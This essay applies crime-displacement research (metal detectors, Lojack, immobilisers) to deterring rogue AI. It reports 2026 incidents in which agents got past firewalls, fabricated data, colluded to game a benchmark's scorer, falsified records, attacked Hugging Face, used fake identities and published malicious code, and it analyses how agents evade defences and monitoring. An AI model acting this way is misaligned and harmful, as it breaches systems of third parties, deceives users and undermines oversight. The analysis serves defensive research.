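American airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, and a 1978 study by the economist William Landes found far fewer hijackings afterwards. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) also studied other kinds of terrorism, using quarterly counts of transnational attacks (those involving more than one country) from 1968 to 1988. Their statistical model forecasts the number of attacks of each kind from the recent numbers of every kind, and they used it to test whether these numbers shifted after each of six policies.

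After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats became less common, but assassinations, kidnappings and hostage sieges in buildings became more common.

Enders explains in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* that terrorist groups, like businesses, try to make good use of limited resources. When one kind of attack starts to require more resources, they switch to a similar kind. They might replace hijackings with kidnappings, for example, since both provide hostages to bargain with. Enders and Sandler also found that some kinds of attack rise and fall together, so a policy that discourages one may discourage another. The fall in diplomatic incidents might be an example.

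The attacks that replace hijackings may do more harm or less. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that when terrorists attacked people instead of buildings, there may have been fewer recorded incidents but more harm to people. If metal detectors turned ten hijackings into five assassinations, the number of attacks would halve, but more people might die, since many hijackings of that period ended with everyone alive.

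The main weakness of this evidence is that it compares the years before and after a policy, and metal detectors were not the only change. In February 1973, for instance, the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, and this threat of punishment may have deterred some of them. A systematic review summarised by Public Safety Canada also concludes that metal detectors reduce hijackings and may lead terrorists to switch to other methods. But the reviewers found almost no high-quality evaluations of any counter-terrorism policy, so their conclusion adds little independent support.

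### Two studies of car trackers

Car theft gives researchers better data, because they can often tell which cars had protection and thefts are common enough to count. Two studies examine the Lojack tracker, a small radio transmitter hidden in the car. When the owner reports a theft, an operator switches the transmitter on and the police follow the signal.

A tracker doesn't stop anyone from driving the car away, so its deterrent effect is easier to separate from its defensive effect. Insurers record a theft even if the police recover the car an hour later, so a fall in recorded thefts suggests that fewer people stole cars in the first place.

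Nothing on the outside of a car showed whether it had a Lojack tracker. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998), Ayres and Levitt studied car theft as the system spread from Massachusetts, where it began in 1986, to other parts of the United States. Theft fell sharply in central cities and more modestly in the rest of the state. According to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the working paper, thefts fell by 50 per cent in Boston, 35 per cent in Newark and almost 20 per cent in Los Angeles and Long Beach after the system arrived.

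Other changes in policing or the economy could account for part of those total declines. Ayres and Levitt estimate that every three trackers in a central city prevented about one theft a year. Other crimes didn't change appreciably, so thieves don't seem to have switched to them in large numbers. Most of the benefit went to people without trackers. Buyers received less than a tenth of it, and Ayres and Levitt think too few people buy trackers as a result.

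Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, studied a programme in Mexico where thieves knew which cars to avoid. Ford fitted free trackers to certain models in four states, starting with the Windstar minivan in Jalisco in 2001, and its dealers advertised which models had them. The same models sold in other states had no tracker. Gonzalez-Navarro used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 to estimate how the programme changed thefts in four groups of cars.

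| Cars | Thefts a year before | Estimated change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford models with trackers | 247 | −119 | 2 |
| Same models in other states | 42 | +22 | 5 |
| Other models in the four states | 3,873 | −298 | 236 |
| Other models in other states | 824 | +42 | 49 |

Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48 per cent. Thefts of the same models elsewhere rose by 52 per cent, but from a much lower level, so the increase offset only about 18 per cent of the reduction. Almost all of this displacement seems to have been to nearby states. Thefts of these models rose by 156 per cent in the closest third of the other states, which were up to 320 kilometres away, while the changes further away were not statistically significant.

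Gonzalez-Navarro thinks thieves stayed with the same models because they were supplying a market for spare parts. A workshop that needs a door for a Windstar has no use for one from a Volkswagen. A bank robber who wants a getaway car could take almost anything, and if most thieves had been that flexible, thefts of other models in the same states should have increased.

But the 18 per cent may not be all of the displacement. The true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate. For other models in the four states, the standard errors in the table give a range from about 760 fewer thefts a year to about 165 more. An increase of 165 would more than offset the 119 thefts that the trackers prevented. The data clearly show that some thefts moved to the same models across the border, but they can't rule out a larger movement to other cars nearby.

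Gonzalez-Navarro compared each group of cars with its own past, because thieves might have moved to any group he used as a comparison. So something else that affected those Ford models at the same time could distort the results. He also used the most distant states as a comparison group, assuming they were unaffected. This reduced the estimated fall in thefts of protected cars from 48 per cent to about 43, and the increase elsewhere was the same.

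### Why hiding the tracker matters

Suppose a thief makes 1,000 pesos from a stolen car if he keeps it and nothing if the police recover it. Each theft costs him 600 pesos in time and tools. Half the cars in his city have trackers, which lead the police to the car. If he can see which cars have them, he steals the others, at a profit of 400 pesos each. If he can't, he expects to make only 500 pesos from a car that costs 600 to steal, so he stops stealing cars. Hidden trackers therefore protect every car, while visible ones leave the cars without trackers exposed, perhaps more than before.

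This explains why the two studies found effects in opposite directions, but probably not why the American effect was so large. Few American drivers bought a tracker, yet Gonzalez-Navarro reports that, on Ayres and Levitt's estimate, trackers in only 2 per cent of cars reduce theft by 60 per cent. In the example, a 2 per cent chance of losing the car would reduce the thief's average takings from 1,000 pesos to 980, which would hardly discourage him.

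If 2 per cent of cars have trackers, someone who steals 50 cars a year has about a 64 per cent chance of taking at least one with a tracker, and the police may follow it to the workshop where he keeps the rest. According to NBER's summary, arrests were three times as common for stolen cars with trackers as for those without, and trackers led to the break-up of 53 workshops in Los Angeles that dismantled stolen cars. Some of the reduction in theft may therefore be due to fear of prison, and some to thieves already being in prison, neither of which is deterrence by denial.

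A rogue AI that doesn't fear arrest could still be deterred by the risk of exposure. Security teams sometimes leave fake passwords on a network that raise an alarm when anyone tries them. If the AI can't tell them from real ones, trying any stolen password risks exposing it, whichever company it steals from. This could also protect companies that have no fake passwords, just as hidden trackers in some cars deterred thefts of cars without them. The deterrent would be much weaker for an AI that could abandon one stolen machine and carry on elsewhere.

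Protection can also be partly hidden. After the first year, Mexican owners had to pay about 100 dollars to keep the tracking service, and only 60 per cent did. A thief could see that a car was a protected model but not whether its owner had paid. The reduction in thefts was 51 per cent in the first year and 44 per cent in the second, so deterrence weakened much less than coverage did. Gonzalez-Navarro notes that thieves may not have known that the service was optional. An AI with access to the terms of sale could learn this by reading them.

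### Engine immobilisers

An immobiliser is an electronic device that prevents a car from starting without the right key. It defeats hot-wiring, once a common way to steal cars. The European Union required immobilisers in all new cars from October 1998. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) uses this rule to study thefts of 24 car models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008.

The rule makes the comparison fairer than most because a car's protection depended on when it was built, not on how much its owner worried about theft. When people choose their own security, those in dangerous areas tend to buy more, which can make security look useless or even harmful. Van Ours and Vollaard compared cars built before and after each model received the device as standard, and adjusted for the car's age, its model and the year.

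Van Ours and Vollaard report that protected cars had a theft rate 72 per cent lower than unprotected ones. Part of that gap arose because thieves switched to older cars. After allowing for this displacement, they put the reduction for protected cars at 46 per cent and the increase for older cars at 26 per cent. But these figures are all changes in the logarithm of the theft rate, which they read directly as percentages. Converted properly, the gap is about 51 per cent, the reduction about 37 per cent and the increase about 30 per cent. The increase is very uncertain, since the data are consistent with anything from almost no displacement to an increase of about two-thirds.

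Van Ours and Vollaard treat their 46 per cent as the overall reduction in car theft, but the overall effect depends on how many cars still lack the device. Suppose half of all cars were protected, and protected and unprotected cars initially had the same theft rate. If thefts then fell by 37 per cent among protected cars and rose by 30 per cent among the rest, total thefts would fall by only about 4 per cent. With nine cars in ten protected, they would fall by about 30 per cent. If this is right, displacement cancels much of the benefit while many easy targets remain, but much less once most of them are gone.

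Immobilisers are less informative about deterrence than trackers are. When a thief breaks into a car but can't start it, the attempt does not appear in a count of stolen cars. The fall in thefts therefore reflects both people who tried and failed and people who didn't try.

The effect also varied greatly with the price of the car. Thefts fell by about half for the two cheapest classes. The estimated fall was smallest for executive cars, at about 15 per cent, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. These cars had been most at risk before immobilisers arrived, with about four times the theft rate of the smallest cars. Van Ours and Vollaard think the effect varied because people who steal cheap cars often want a joyride or a lift home after a night out, while professionals steal expensive cars to sell.

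Some professional thieves got around the device by stealing keys from showrooms, restaurants or the owners' homes, and others could load the car onto a truck. About ten years after the device appeared, thieves also learnt to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key. Even so, the device remained about equally effective, on average, in cars built up to ten years after it became standard. Van Ours and Vollaard also checked whether thieves had moved to motorcycles, but motorcycle theft had been falling since at least 1995.

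Immobilisers may also have slightly protected cars that didn't have them, an effect known as diffusion of benefits. Thieves couldn't see an immobiliser, but they could estimate a car's age from its number plate and recognise old models such as the Peugeot 205, which never had the device as standard. Cars from the last year before the change looked much like protected ones, and thieves took fewer of them than of slightly older cars. Van Ours and Vollaard don't have the earlier data needed to tell whether the resemblance was the reason.

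### How often does crime move?

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crimes harder or less rewarding in particular situations. The evaluations allowed 574 checks for whether crime moved elsewhere (displacement) or also fell elsewhere (diffusion of benefits). Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of the checks and diffusion in 27 per cent. Where crime did move, the increase elsewhere tended to be smaller than the reduction at the protected place.

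Their review is good evidence against the common assumption that crime always moves, but much weaker evidence about how much moves. As the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing explains, two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, which is far from showing that the measure caused it. The 26 per cent is a share of checks, so it doesn't mean that 26 per cent of crimes moved. The evaluations could also detect displacement only where researchers looked for it, and about half of the more than 200 available gave the reviewers no information they could use to assess this. If burglars from a protected estate start selling stolen phones in another city, a researcher who counts burglaries in the neighbouring streets will record no displacement.

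Hardening some targets often benefits unprotected ones too, because offenders misjudge the protection. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, argue that offenders are unsure how far the increased risk extends and overestimate how unrewarding particular crimes have become. A burglar who hears about new locks at Kirkholt may avoid the whole estate because he doesn't know which houses have them.

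Diffusion will probably be weaker against a well-informed AI where it depends on attackers' mistakes, but it could survive where attackers can't find out which targets are protected. An AI that could read the council's list of addresses would know which houses had no locks and go to those. But if it had no way to find out which cars had hidden trackers, it could still avoid the unprotected ones, just as the thief in that example makes no mistake when he leaves every car alone.

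### Why displacement might be larger for an AI

Hardening a target tends to displace only some attacks when other targets are poor substitutes, when offenders are opportunists, and when their skills don't transfer easily. Each of these conditions may apply less to an AI, although that depends partly on its goals.

In Mexico, a thief could replace a protected Windstar only with another Windstar, which could mean driving to another state. An AI that wants money or computing time has many possible sources and may be able to search them with little effort. If one cloud company improves its security, the AI can look for a weaker one without travelling or finding new buyers, so displacement could be almost complete.

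By contrast, if the AI wants to disable the one system that can shut it down, attacking a different company won't help. It has to find another way into the same system, wait, or give up. Hardening is therefore more likely to prevent attacks on a unique target than on one of many suppliers of the same thing. The defender of a unique target mainly has to worry that the attacker will change methods, as the thieves who stole car keys did.

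Some AI agents may behave like joyriders. An agent that breaks into a server only to finish a task faster might do the task properly if the server is secure, or report that it can't finish. But Lemieux and Abouzeid describe agents in 2026 that found an approved route blocked and used one of their own instead. An AI with a long-term goal that needs a lot of money would be more like a professional car thief. The immobiliser results suggest that a single obstacle may have little effect on such an attacker, even if it greatly reduces casual attempts.

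Human skills are also slow to change. Someone who has spent years hot-wiring cars can't reprogram an engine's electronics the next day, and when one thief learns how, other thieves don't automatically learn it too. An AI may already know several ways to attack a system, and its copies can share any new one. The ten years car thieves took to defeat immobilisers are therefore a poor guide to how long a software defence would hold up against an AI. Physical obstacles may last longer, because an AI that knows how to tow a car still needs a robot or a human accomplice to do it.

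Hardening some targets may not displace attacks by an AI that can attack many targets at once. If a burglar can rob only one house a night and half the houses on a street install good locks, he robs one of the others, and their risk doubles. An AI with enough copies to attack every company in an industry would attack the unprotected half whether or not the other half hardened its defenses. A study that measured displacement in the usual way would find none, which would look encouraging even though the unprotected companies were no safer.

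In practice, an AI's capacity would have some limit, since each copy uses computing time. It might also need a fixed amount of a resource, such as 1,000 servers. If one company hardens its systems and the AI can no longer take 400 servers from it, the AI may take 400 more from other companies. Hardening would then move the thefts without reducing the total, even though the AI could attack every company at once.

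The studies of human offenders therefore support a prediction about the direction of an AI's response, if the AI compares its options. If one target becomes visibly harder to attack and a close substitute doesn't, the AI should attack the first less and the second at least as much as before. If some targets are protected but the AI can't tell which, attacks on unprotected targets should fall as well, as long as it would lose enough by choosing wrong.

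The same studies can't predict how large either effect would be for a rogue AI. The 18 per cent in Mexico reflects the market for Ford parts and the distance between states, and the 30 per cent in the Netherlands reflects how many old, easily stolen cars were still on the road. Displacement could be close to 100 per cent for a rogue AI that wants computing time and close to zero for one that wants a particular set of files.

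## What have AI agents done when a target was blocked?

AI agents that ran into firewalls, failed requests or suspicious humans in 2026 often tried another route, as human offenders sometimes do. These cases give a first idea of how agents respond to defences.

When an agent holds back, the reason may be unrelated to its target's defences. For example, an agent that could finish a task faster by breaking into a company's server may refrain because it expects to fail, because it expects someone to catch and penalise it, or because it recognises that the break-in is wrong or unauthorised. Only the first reason is deterrence by denial. An agent that refrained for that reason would enter if the company accidentally left the server open. An agent that worried only about getting caught would enter once the monitoring stopped. An agent that refrained because the break-in was wrong or unauthorised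 would stay out in both cases.

An alarm deters by denial if it cuts the connection before the agent can copy anything. If it only leads the developer to retrain the agent a week later, it deters by the threat of punishment.

### When ordinary requests for data failed

Some agents turned to hacking even though their work had nothing to do with computer security. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research lab Transluce, examines tens of thousands of requests that agents apparently sent through a free web-scanning service to get around access restrictions. It describes three cases in which agents failed to get data in the normal way and then looked for security flaws in the site that held it. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* describes what the agents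 were looking for.

| Site and date in 2026 | What the agents wanted | What they did after ordinary requests failed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico's digital library, 25–26 May | A photograph | Sent seven probes for security flaws | No sign of success |
| Data USA, a public data service, 28 May | Education statistics | Sent 12 probes | No sign of success |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, 20–21 June | Pharmaceutical data | Probed the main site, then tried another server | Got the file from the other server |

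In the Australian case, a firewall blocked the agents from downloading the file, and they probed the site within minutes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) reports that when the probing failed, they fetched the file from a pre-production server, where organisations test changes before publishing them. The file was public, so the agents exposed nothing secret.

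This was displacement in its simplest form. Even an agent that needs one particular file can go elsewhere if a less protected machine holds an identical copy. The firewall blocked the agents at the main site but did not stop them from getting the data.

At the New Mexico library and Data USA, the agents seem to have stopped after a handful of probes. They may have concluded that more probes would fail, which would be deterrence by denial, but only after an attempt. Or they may have run out of time or found the data elsewhere. The scanning service recorded their requests but not their reasoning, and some requests may be missing from its records. In June, agents tried to register an account with the service, which would have let them keep later requests private.

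The agents also lost very little when a probe failed. It took a moment's computing, and they could go back to ordinary requests afterwards, so their attack threshold was close to zero. An agent that calculated its chances would make a few attempts even at terrible odds. An agent that had learnt in training to try everything would do so too, and its requests would look much the same.

A follow-up by the same group, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that hacking was a small part of what the agents did. On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, apparently to answer a public benchmark's question about school counsellors and bullying. They made one crude hacking attempt, which failed. At Library and Archives Canada, where agents wanted divorce records from 1905 to 1911, 13 of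 899 requests were attacks. These also appear to have failed. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute them to OpenAI, whose agents they link to two of the three earlier cases.

Mint reports that an OpenAI model in training, which was researching public medicine online, entered an Australian service for Medicare statistics on 18 June. According to the Australian government, it accessed public and non-public files, but none with individual medical information. OpenAI told the agency about the access in September. A volunteer post listed on Transluce's *Incident Investigations* describes Grok 4.5, two GLM models and models from MiniMax trying to get past registration and bot checks at the US Environmental Protection Agency during benchmark runs, with no confirmed success.

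### Routes that defenders did not expect

An agent that can't get what it was sent for can also end up harming its own user. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe an internal OpenAI model that was asked in May for earnings data by county and couldn't retrieve it. The model tried disposable email addresses, searched for leaked access keys, and logged in with one of them. It still couldn't get the data, so it invented nine values and claimed to have copied them from the website's chart. Anyone counting attacks on data providers would have recorded a successful defence, because the provider's data stayed protected, even though the user received false figures.

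Agents can also learn how a defence works by watching it. According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, agents began posting links on a dormant German wiki in late May. A moderator cleaned up the pages on 2 June, but from 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. By 19 June they had noticed that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and they started making backup copies with names that began with ZZZ. The activity stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down.

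The moderator's work was visible, as deterrence by denial requires, but it was also predictable and easy to get around, so seeing it helped the agents plan. Publicising a defence is a bad idea if it stops working once someone understands it.

### The check that did not exist

The July attack on Hugging Face left much richer evidence, because investigators could read some of the agents' reasoning as well as their messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research.

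OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. Some tasks turned out to be impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw. Agents with these tasks started looking for ways to cheat. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared software repository.

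Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted it and passed, but they had concluded from the benchmark's paper that the scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI hadn't implemented any such check.

This is the closest thing to deterrence by denial in the 2026 record. The agents could have cheated successfully, but they didn't try because they thought cheating would fail. Nobody had to identify or threaten them. The defence worked entirely through their beliefs, as when an attacker mistakes a weak defence for a strong one.

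The agents' mistaken belief that there was a check also had a harmful side effect. They still wanted to pass, so they tried to get past the check. They tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, falsify the records of what they had done, and tamper with the scoring. They then attacked Hugging Face in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. If they had known there was no check, they would probably have cheated on the benchmark and left Hugging Face alone.

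### Did the agents weigh their chances?

The messages suggest that some agents weighed what they would lose by failing. The agents called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen the flag, because they thought the scorer would find the flag in its transcript and disqualify it. Some agents looked for others that were poisoned or nearly out of computing budget and asked them to risk their own tasks by running experiments. One assured a poisoned agent that there would be "NO scoring value loss". Agents also warned one that had not yet seen its flag not to try a new way of faking a legitimate result, because a failed attempt could expose the flag and spoil its chances.

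This is what the attack threshold predicts. Failing left an agent with a clean record worse off than not trying, so it needed better odds of success to justify an attempt than a poisoned agent, which had almost nothing left to lose. Some poisoned agents also deleted their local logs, even though they thought the scorer probably used another copy. If deleting a file has no downside, even a small chance that it helps is reason enough to do it.

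Lemieux and Abouzeid think that rational choice theory, which explains crime by what offenders expect to gain and lose, only partly fits the incidents, because the offending agent loses nothing. The agents didn't face prison or bankruptcy, but an agent that wanted to pass could lose its chance of passing, and at least some agents treated that as a loss.

Some agents, however, volunteered for experiments that helped the group but put their own results at risk. Similar behavior in a rogue AI with many copies would make denial harder, because a copy whose failure teaches the others something useful has a reason to attack even when its own chance of success is tiny.

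There is also a hint that more agents joined in when success looked more likely. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet. That day, agents tried to create accounts and asked for access to private datasets, with little success. Early on 11 July, one agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's servers. After a second agent confirmed it, hundreds dropped other projects to join in. Of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours, more than 90 per cent took part.

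Without the weakness, many of those agents might never have attacked. But they may have joined because others were joining. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers, and the agents learned that the attack could succeed at the same time as they were asked to help. It is hard to tell from the messages alone why they joined. Wijk and colleagues also warn that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

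### Why the attack happened and why it ended

Investigators agree on who carried out the attack but not on why. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, Hugging Face's investigators thought the attacker had inferred that Hugging Face stored the benchmark's solutions and wanted to copy them. OpenAI found that most of the agents already had the right flag and were trying to satisfy a requirement that the grader never checked. Wijk and colleagues likewise think the agents mainly wanted information about the scorer, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

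Schneier (2026) notes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content the intruders accessed was five datasets whose names suggested a link to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. That fits either motive, because such files could contain both solutions and clues about scoring.

The agents' motive affects which defence would have removed their reason to attack. If they wanted solutions, Hugging Face or its customers could have stored them elsewhere, making a successful break-in less valuable. If they wanted to understand the scorer, moving the solutions might have made little difference, because the agents were prepared to search a large company's servers for a clue that might not be there. OpenAI could have removed that motive more easily by telling agents how it would score them and giving them credit for reporting that a task was impossible, which would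 have been a better alternative to attacking.

Activity fell sharply from 12 July. Many of the agents' runs, including those of the attack's main coordinators, ended at about the same time, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. The agents had also found nothing useful about the scorer. On 13 July, Hugging Face cut off their access. Disappointing results may have discouraged some agents, which would be a form of denial, but the ended runs would have reduced activity anyway.

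The agents were detected too late for the incident to show how they would have responded to detection. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Hugging Face's security software connected the early signs of the intrusion but did not rate the alert as serious enough to wake the on-call team. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company later detected the intrusion and analysed it largely with its own AI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

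Removing the agents' means of communication did not help for long. OpenAI rebuilt the shared repository after an outage on 4 July, which wiped an earlier message board, but agents working on ExploitGym had set up a new one by 8 July. The repository still allowed this, so a new group of agents could rediscover how to do it. A burglar who gives up may discourage others from trying, but a newly started agent doesn't necessarily know that anyone has failed before it.

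The set-up was also unusually permissive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that the models had reduced safeguards, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model behind the attack as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. The attack is evidence of what such agents may do, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often released products would do it.

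### The British tests

Unlike the other investigations, the *Incident Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, also counts the runs in which nothing went wrong. It covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

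Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. Such actions occurred in about 21 per cent of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and about 3 per cent of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, so the total makes the behaviour look more widespread than it was.

In some runs, the institute's instructions mistakenly led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. Believing the intended route was blocked probably contributed to the agents' behavior, but it can't fully explain it, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

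In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. A human maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent invented several identities to pressure them. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under another name. The maintainer refused the code. Elsewhere, a member of the public who suspected a file was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment.

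Human caution worked well here as a defence but rather badly as a deterrent, since the challenge seems to have led the agent to hide what it was doing. The maintainer's suspicion made the agent less likely to succeed with that identity, but the agent could create a new one with almost no effort. A reviewer who required contributors to have a long public record would have made each failure a bigger setback.

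AISI also reports that no agent tried to break out of its test environment or attack the institute's own systems. These agents already had internet access, so they had less reason to break out than OpenAI's agents did. The lack of attempts is therefore weak evidence of successful deterrence, even though agents often explore such environments.

### When an agent recognised that it should stop

Lemieux and Abouzeid describe four incidents at Anthropic in which an agent didn't know, or didn't accept, that a target was off limits. They happened during security exercises, built by an outside partner, in which Claude models were supposed to attack only simulated systems. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but it had been left open by mistake. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were in scope. In each incident, one agent worked for between 10 and 34 hours.

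In the most serious case, Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and needed an email address to register. It tried to find money for a phone number so that it could open an email account. When that failed, it turned to disposable email services. PyPI had blocked some of these, but that did little more than make the agent look for one that wasn't blocked, which it found. After it published the package, 15 systems installed it, and the agent used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

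In its reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly described its situation as a simulation. In its first report, in July, Anthropic treated this as part of the evidence that the cause was mostly operational. By September, the company had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards believing it was in a simulation. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour can be as self-serving as a human's, so a transcript in which an agent says it stopped for fear of failure would not prove that this was the real reason.

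Other models were easier to stop. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but treated being able to reach the company's systems as permission to attack them. When Anthropic added signs that the attack was unauthorised, the rate of attacks fell significantly. An internal research model stopped without these signs once it recognised that the company was real.

The added signs did not make the systems harder to break into, so the fall in attacks was not deterrence by denial and should not be counted as evidence for hardening targets. Most likely, Opus 4.7 attacked less because it learned from the signs that it lacked permission. It might also have inferred that somebody was watching, since a sign forbidding entry suggests that the owner cares about trespassers.

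Recognizing that a target was off limits restrained agents much less at Hugging Face. Some refused to join the attack, one of them calling it "clearly unethical", but most took part even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was out of scope. Perhaps encouragement from hundreds of other agents outweighed the rule, or that model gave rules little weight. Clear statements about what is off limits are an easy and useful safeguard for systems like Opus 4.7, but they offer far less protection against a rogue AI, which may not care whether it has permission.

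Anthropic also repeated its tests with newer models, which acted harmfully in about 30 per cent of runs, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. This difference suggests that a model's inclinations can matter as much as the defences it faces.

### Experiments on risk

It is hard to tell from an incident why an agent stopped, because a firewall may at the same time lower the chance of success, signal that access is forbidden and suggest that someone is monitoring the site. An experimenter can change these one at a time.

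In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues put GPT-4 in charge of a simulated stock portfolio and gave it an illegal insider tip. It often traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its manager. Among other things, the researchers varied how likely it seemed that someone would catch the trade. This tested the effect of expected detection, not denial, since the trade stood to make money whether or not anyone caught it. GPT-4 is also far less capable than the agents of 2026.

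In a follow-up to its own incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit it might have caused harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. But the experiment measured what the model admitted afterwards, and an agent that expects to be observed can become more secretive without attacking any less.

Lemieux and Abouzeid also cite a developer's tests, which found a hundredfold reduction when agents ran in the set-up used for its products. But that set-up combines several safeguards, so we can't tell from the total effect which of them mattered. The gambling experiments by Mikaelson and colleagues did give models explicit probabilities, but the odds were always even and there was no target to attack.

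None of these experiments varied only the chance of success. One that did could give an agent a task that it can complete by an approved route, for a score of 20, or by breaking into a simulated server, for a score of 100. The agent has time to try only one, so a failed break-in scores zero. To maximize its average score, it should attack when its chance of success is above 20 per cent.

The researchers would then set that chance at 90, 50, 30, 10 or 1 per cent in different runs, keeping the monitoring, penalties and statements about permission the same. They would count how often the agent began a break-in, including failed attempts. If denial deters the agent, attempts should fall steeply somewhere between the 30 and 10 per cent settings.

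A second version would give the agent enough time to return to the approved route after a failed attack. A calculating agent should then attack even with a 1 per cent chance of success, because it would lose nothing by failing. If the agent attacked equally often in both versions and at every chance of success, it would probably be acting out of habit, and better defences would probably do little to dissuade it. If it never attacked in either version, something other than the odds would be holding it back, such as a rule against break-ins.

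The experiment would need around 90 runs at each level to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the attempt rate from 50 to 30 per cent, at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Researchers could also add a second, less protected server to measure displacement, and let some agents judge the defences for themselves instead of reading the odds in a prompt.

A harder problem is that the agent may realise it is in an experiment. In one set of simulated scenarios that Lemieux and Abouzeid discuss, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the possibility that it was being tested in 12 of 20 runs. An agent that suspects a test might behave well to impress the researchers, or attack because it thinks nothing real is at stake. Comparing different levels of security would still be informative if agents were equally likely to suspect a test at each level, but an almost impregnable server might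 make them more suspicious.

### Attacks nobody recorded

People learn about an incident when an agent does something wrong and somebody notices and publishes it. Lemieux and Abouzeid acknowledge that their collection of 18 incidents includes no documented cases in which agents stayed within the rules. Like the counts of terrorist attacks, the collection leaves out any attacker that saw the defences and gave up, so defences may deter agents better than the incidents suggest.

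Even the British tests only partly solve this problem. AISI can count the 112 runs without an unsanctioned action, but that count does not distinguish agents that never thought of attacking a real organisation from agents that considered it and decided the odds were too poor. Researchers would have to search the transcripts of those runs for agents that noticed an opportunity, estimated their chances and declined, and treat the agents' stated reasons with some caution.

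The agents' goals also differed from those of the rogue AI that worries people most. Nearly all the agents were trying to finish a task somebody had given them, and they did not appear to be seeking lasting power. Training may have made them persistent. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, attempts to probe for weaknesses became more common during one training run behind the Hugging Face attack, and the training reinforced them. An agent whose training has rewarded probing may keep doing it however unlikely it is to succeed.

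A system with long-term plans could be easier to deter, since it would lose far more if exposed than the few seconds an agent looking for a photograph loses when a probe fails. But if it waited and prepared quietly instead, a list of failed attempts wouldn't include those preparations.

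## How much would have to be hardened, and would it hold?

When one route was blocked, AI agents in 2026 often looked for another. A defence therefore lowers a persistent AI's chance of success only if it covers every route the AI could realistically take, or a step that all of them share.

Suppose there are ten ways into a company's network, each with a 30 per cent chance of success. The company reduces nine of them to 1 per cent but overlooks the tenth, an old account belonging to a supplier. The average chance across the ten routes falls from 30 per cent to 3.9 per cent, but an AI that can identify and use the tenth route still has a 30 per cent chance. If it attacks only when its chance of success is at least 20 per cent, the nine improvements have not deterred it.

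The improvements may still be worth having. If the AI can try all ten routes and the attempts are independent, they reduce the chance that at least one succeeds from 97 per cent to 36 per cent. They would also deter an AI that had only one attempt and couldn't tell the routes apart, because its chance of success would be 3.9 per cent. But a capable AI might well find the weak route before making its attempt.

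The defender's job is much easier if every route leads through the same step. An AI that wants to steal a model's weights may find ten ways into the network, but it also has to get the files out. If there is only one way out and it has a 1 per cent chance of working, the AI's chance of stealing the weights is at most 1 per cent, however easily it gets in. Such bottlenecks are harder to find when the AI wants money, which it could take from thousands of different companies.

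### Limits that apply to any attacker

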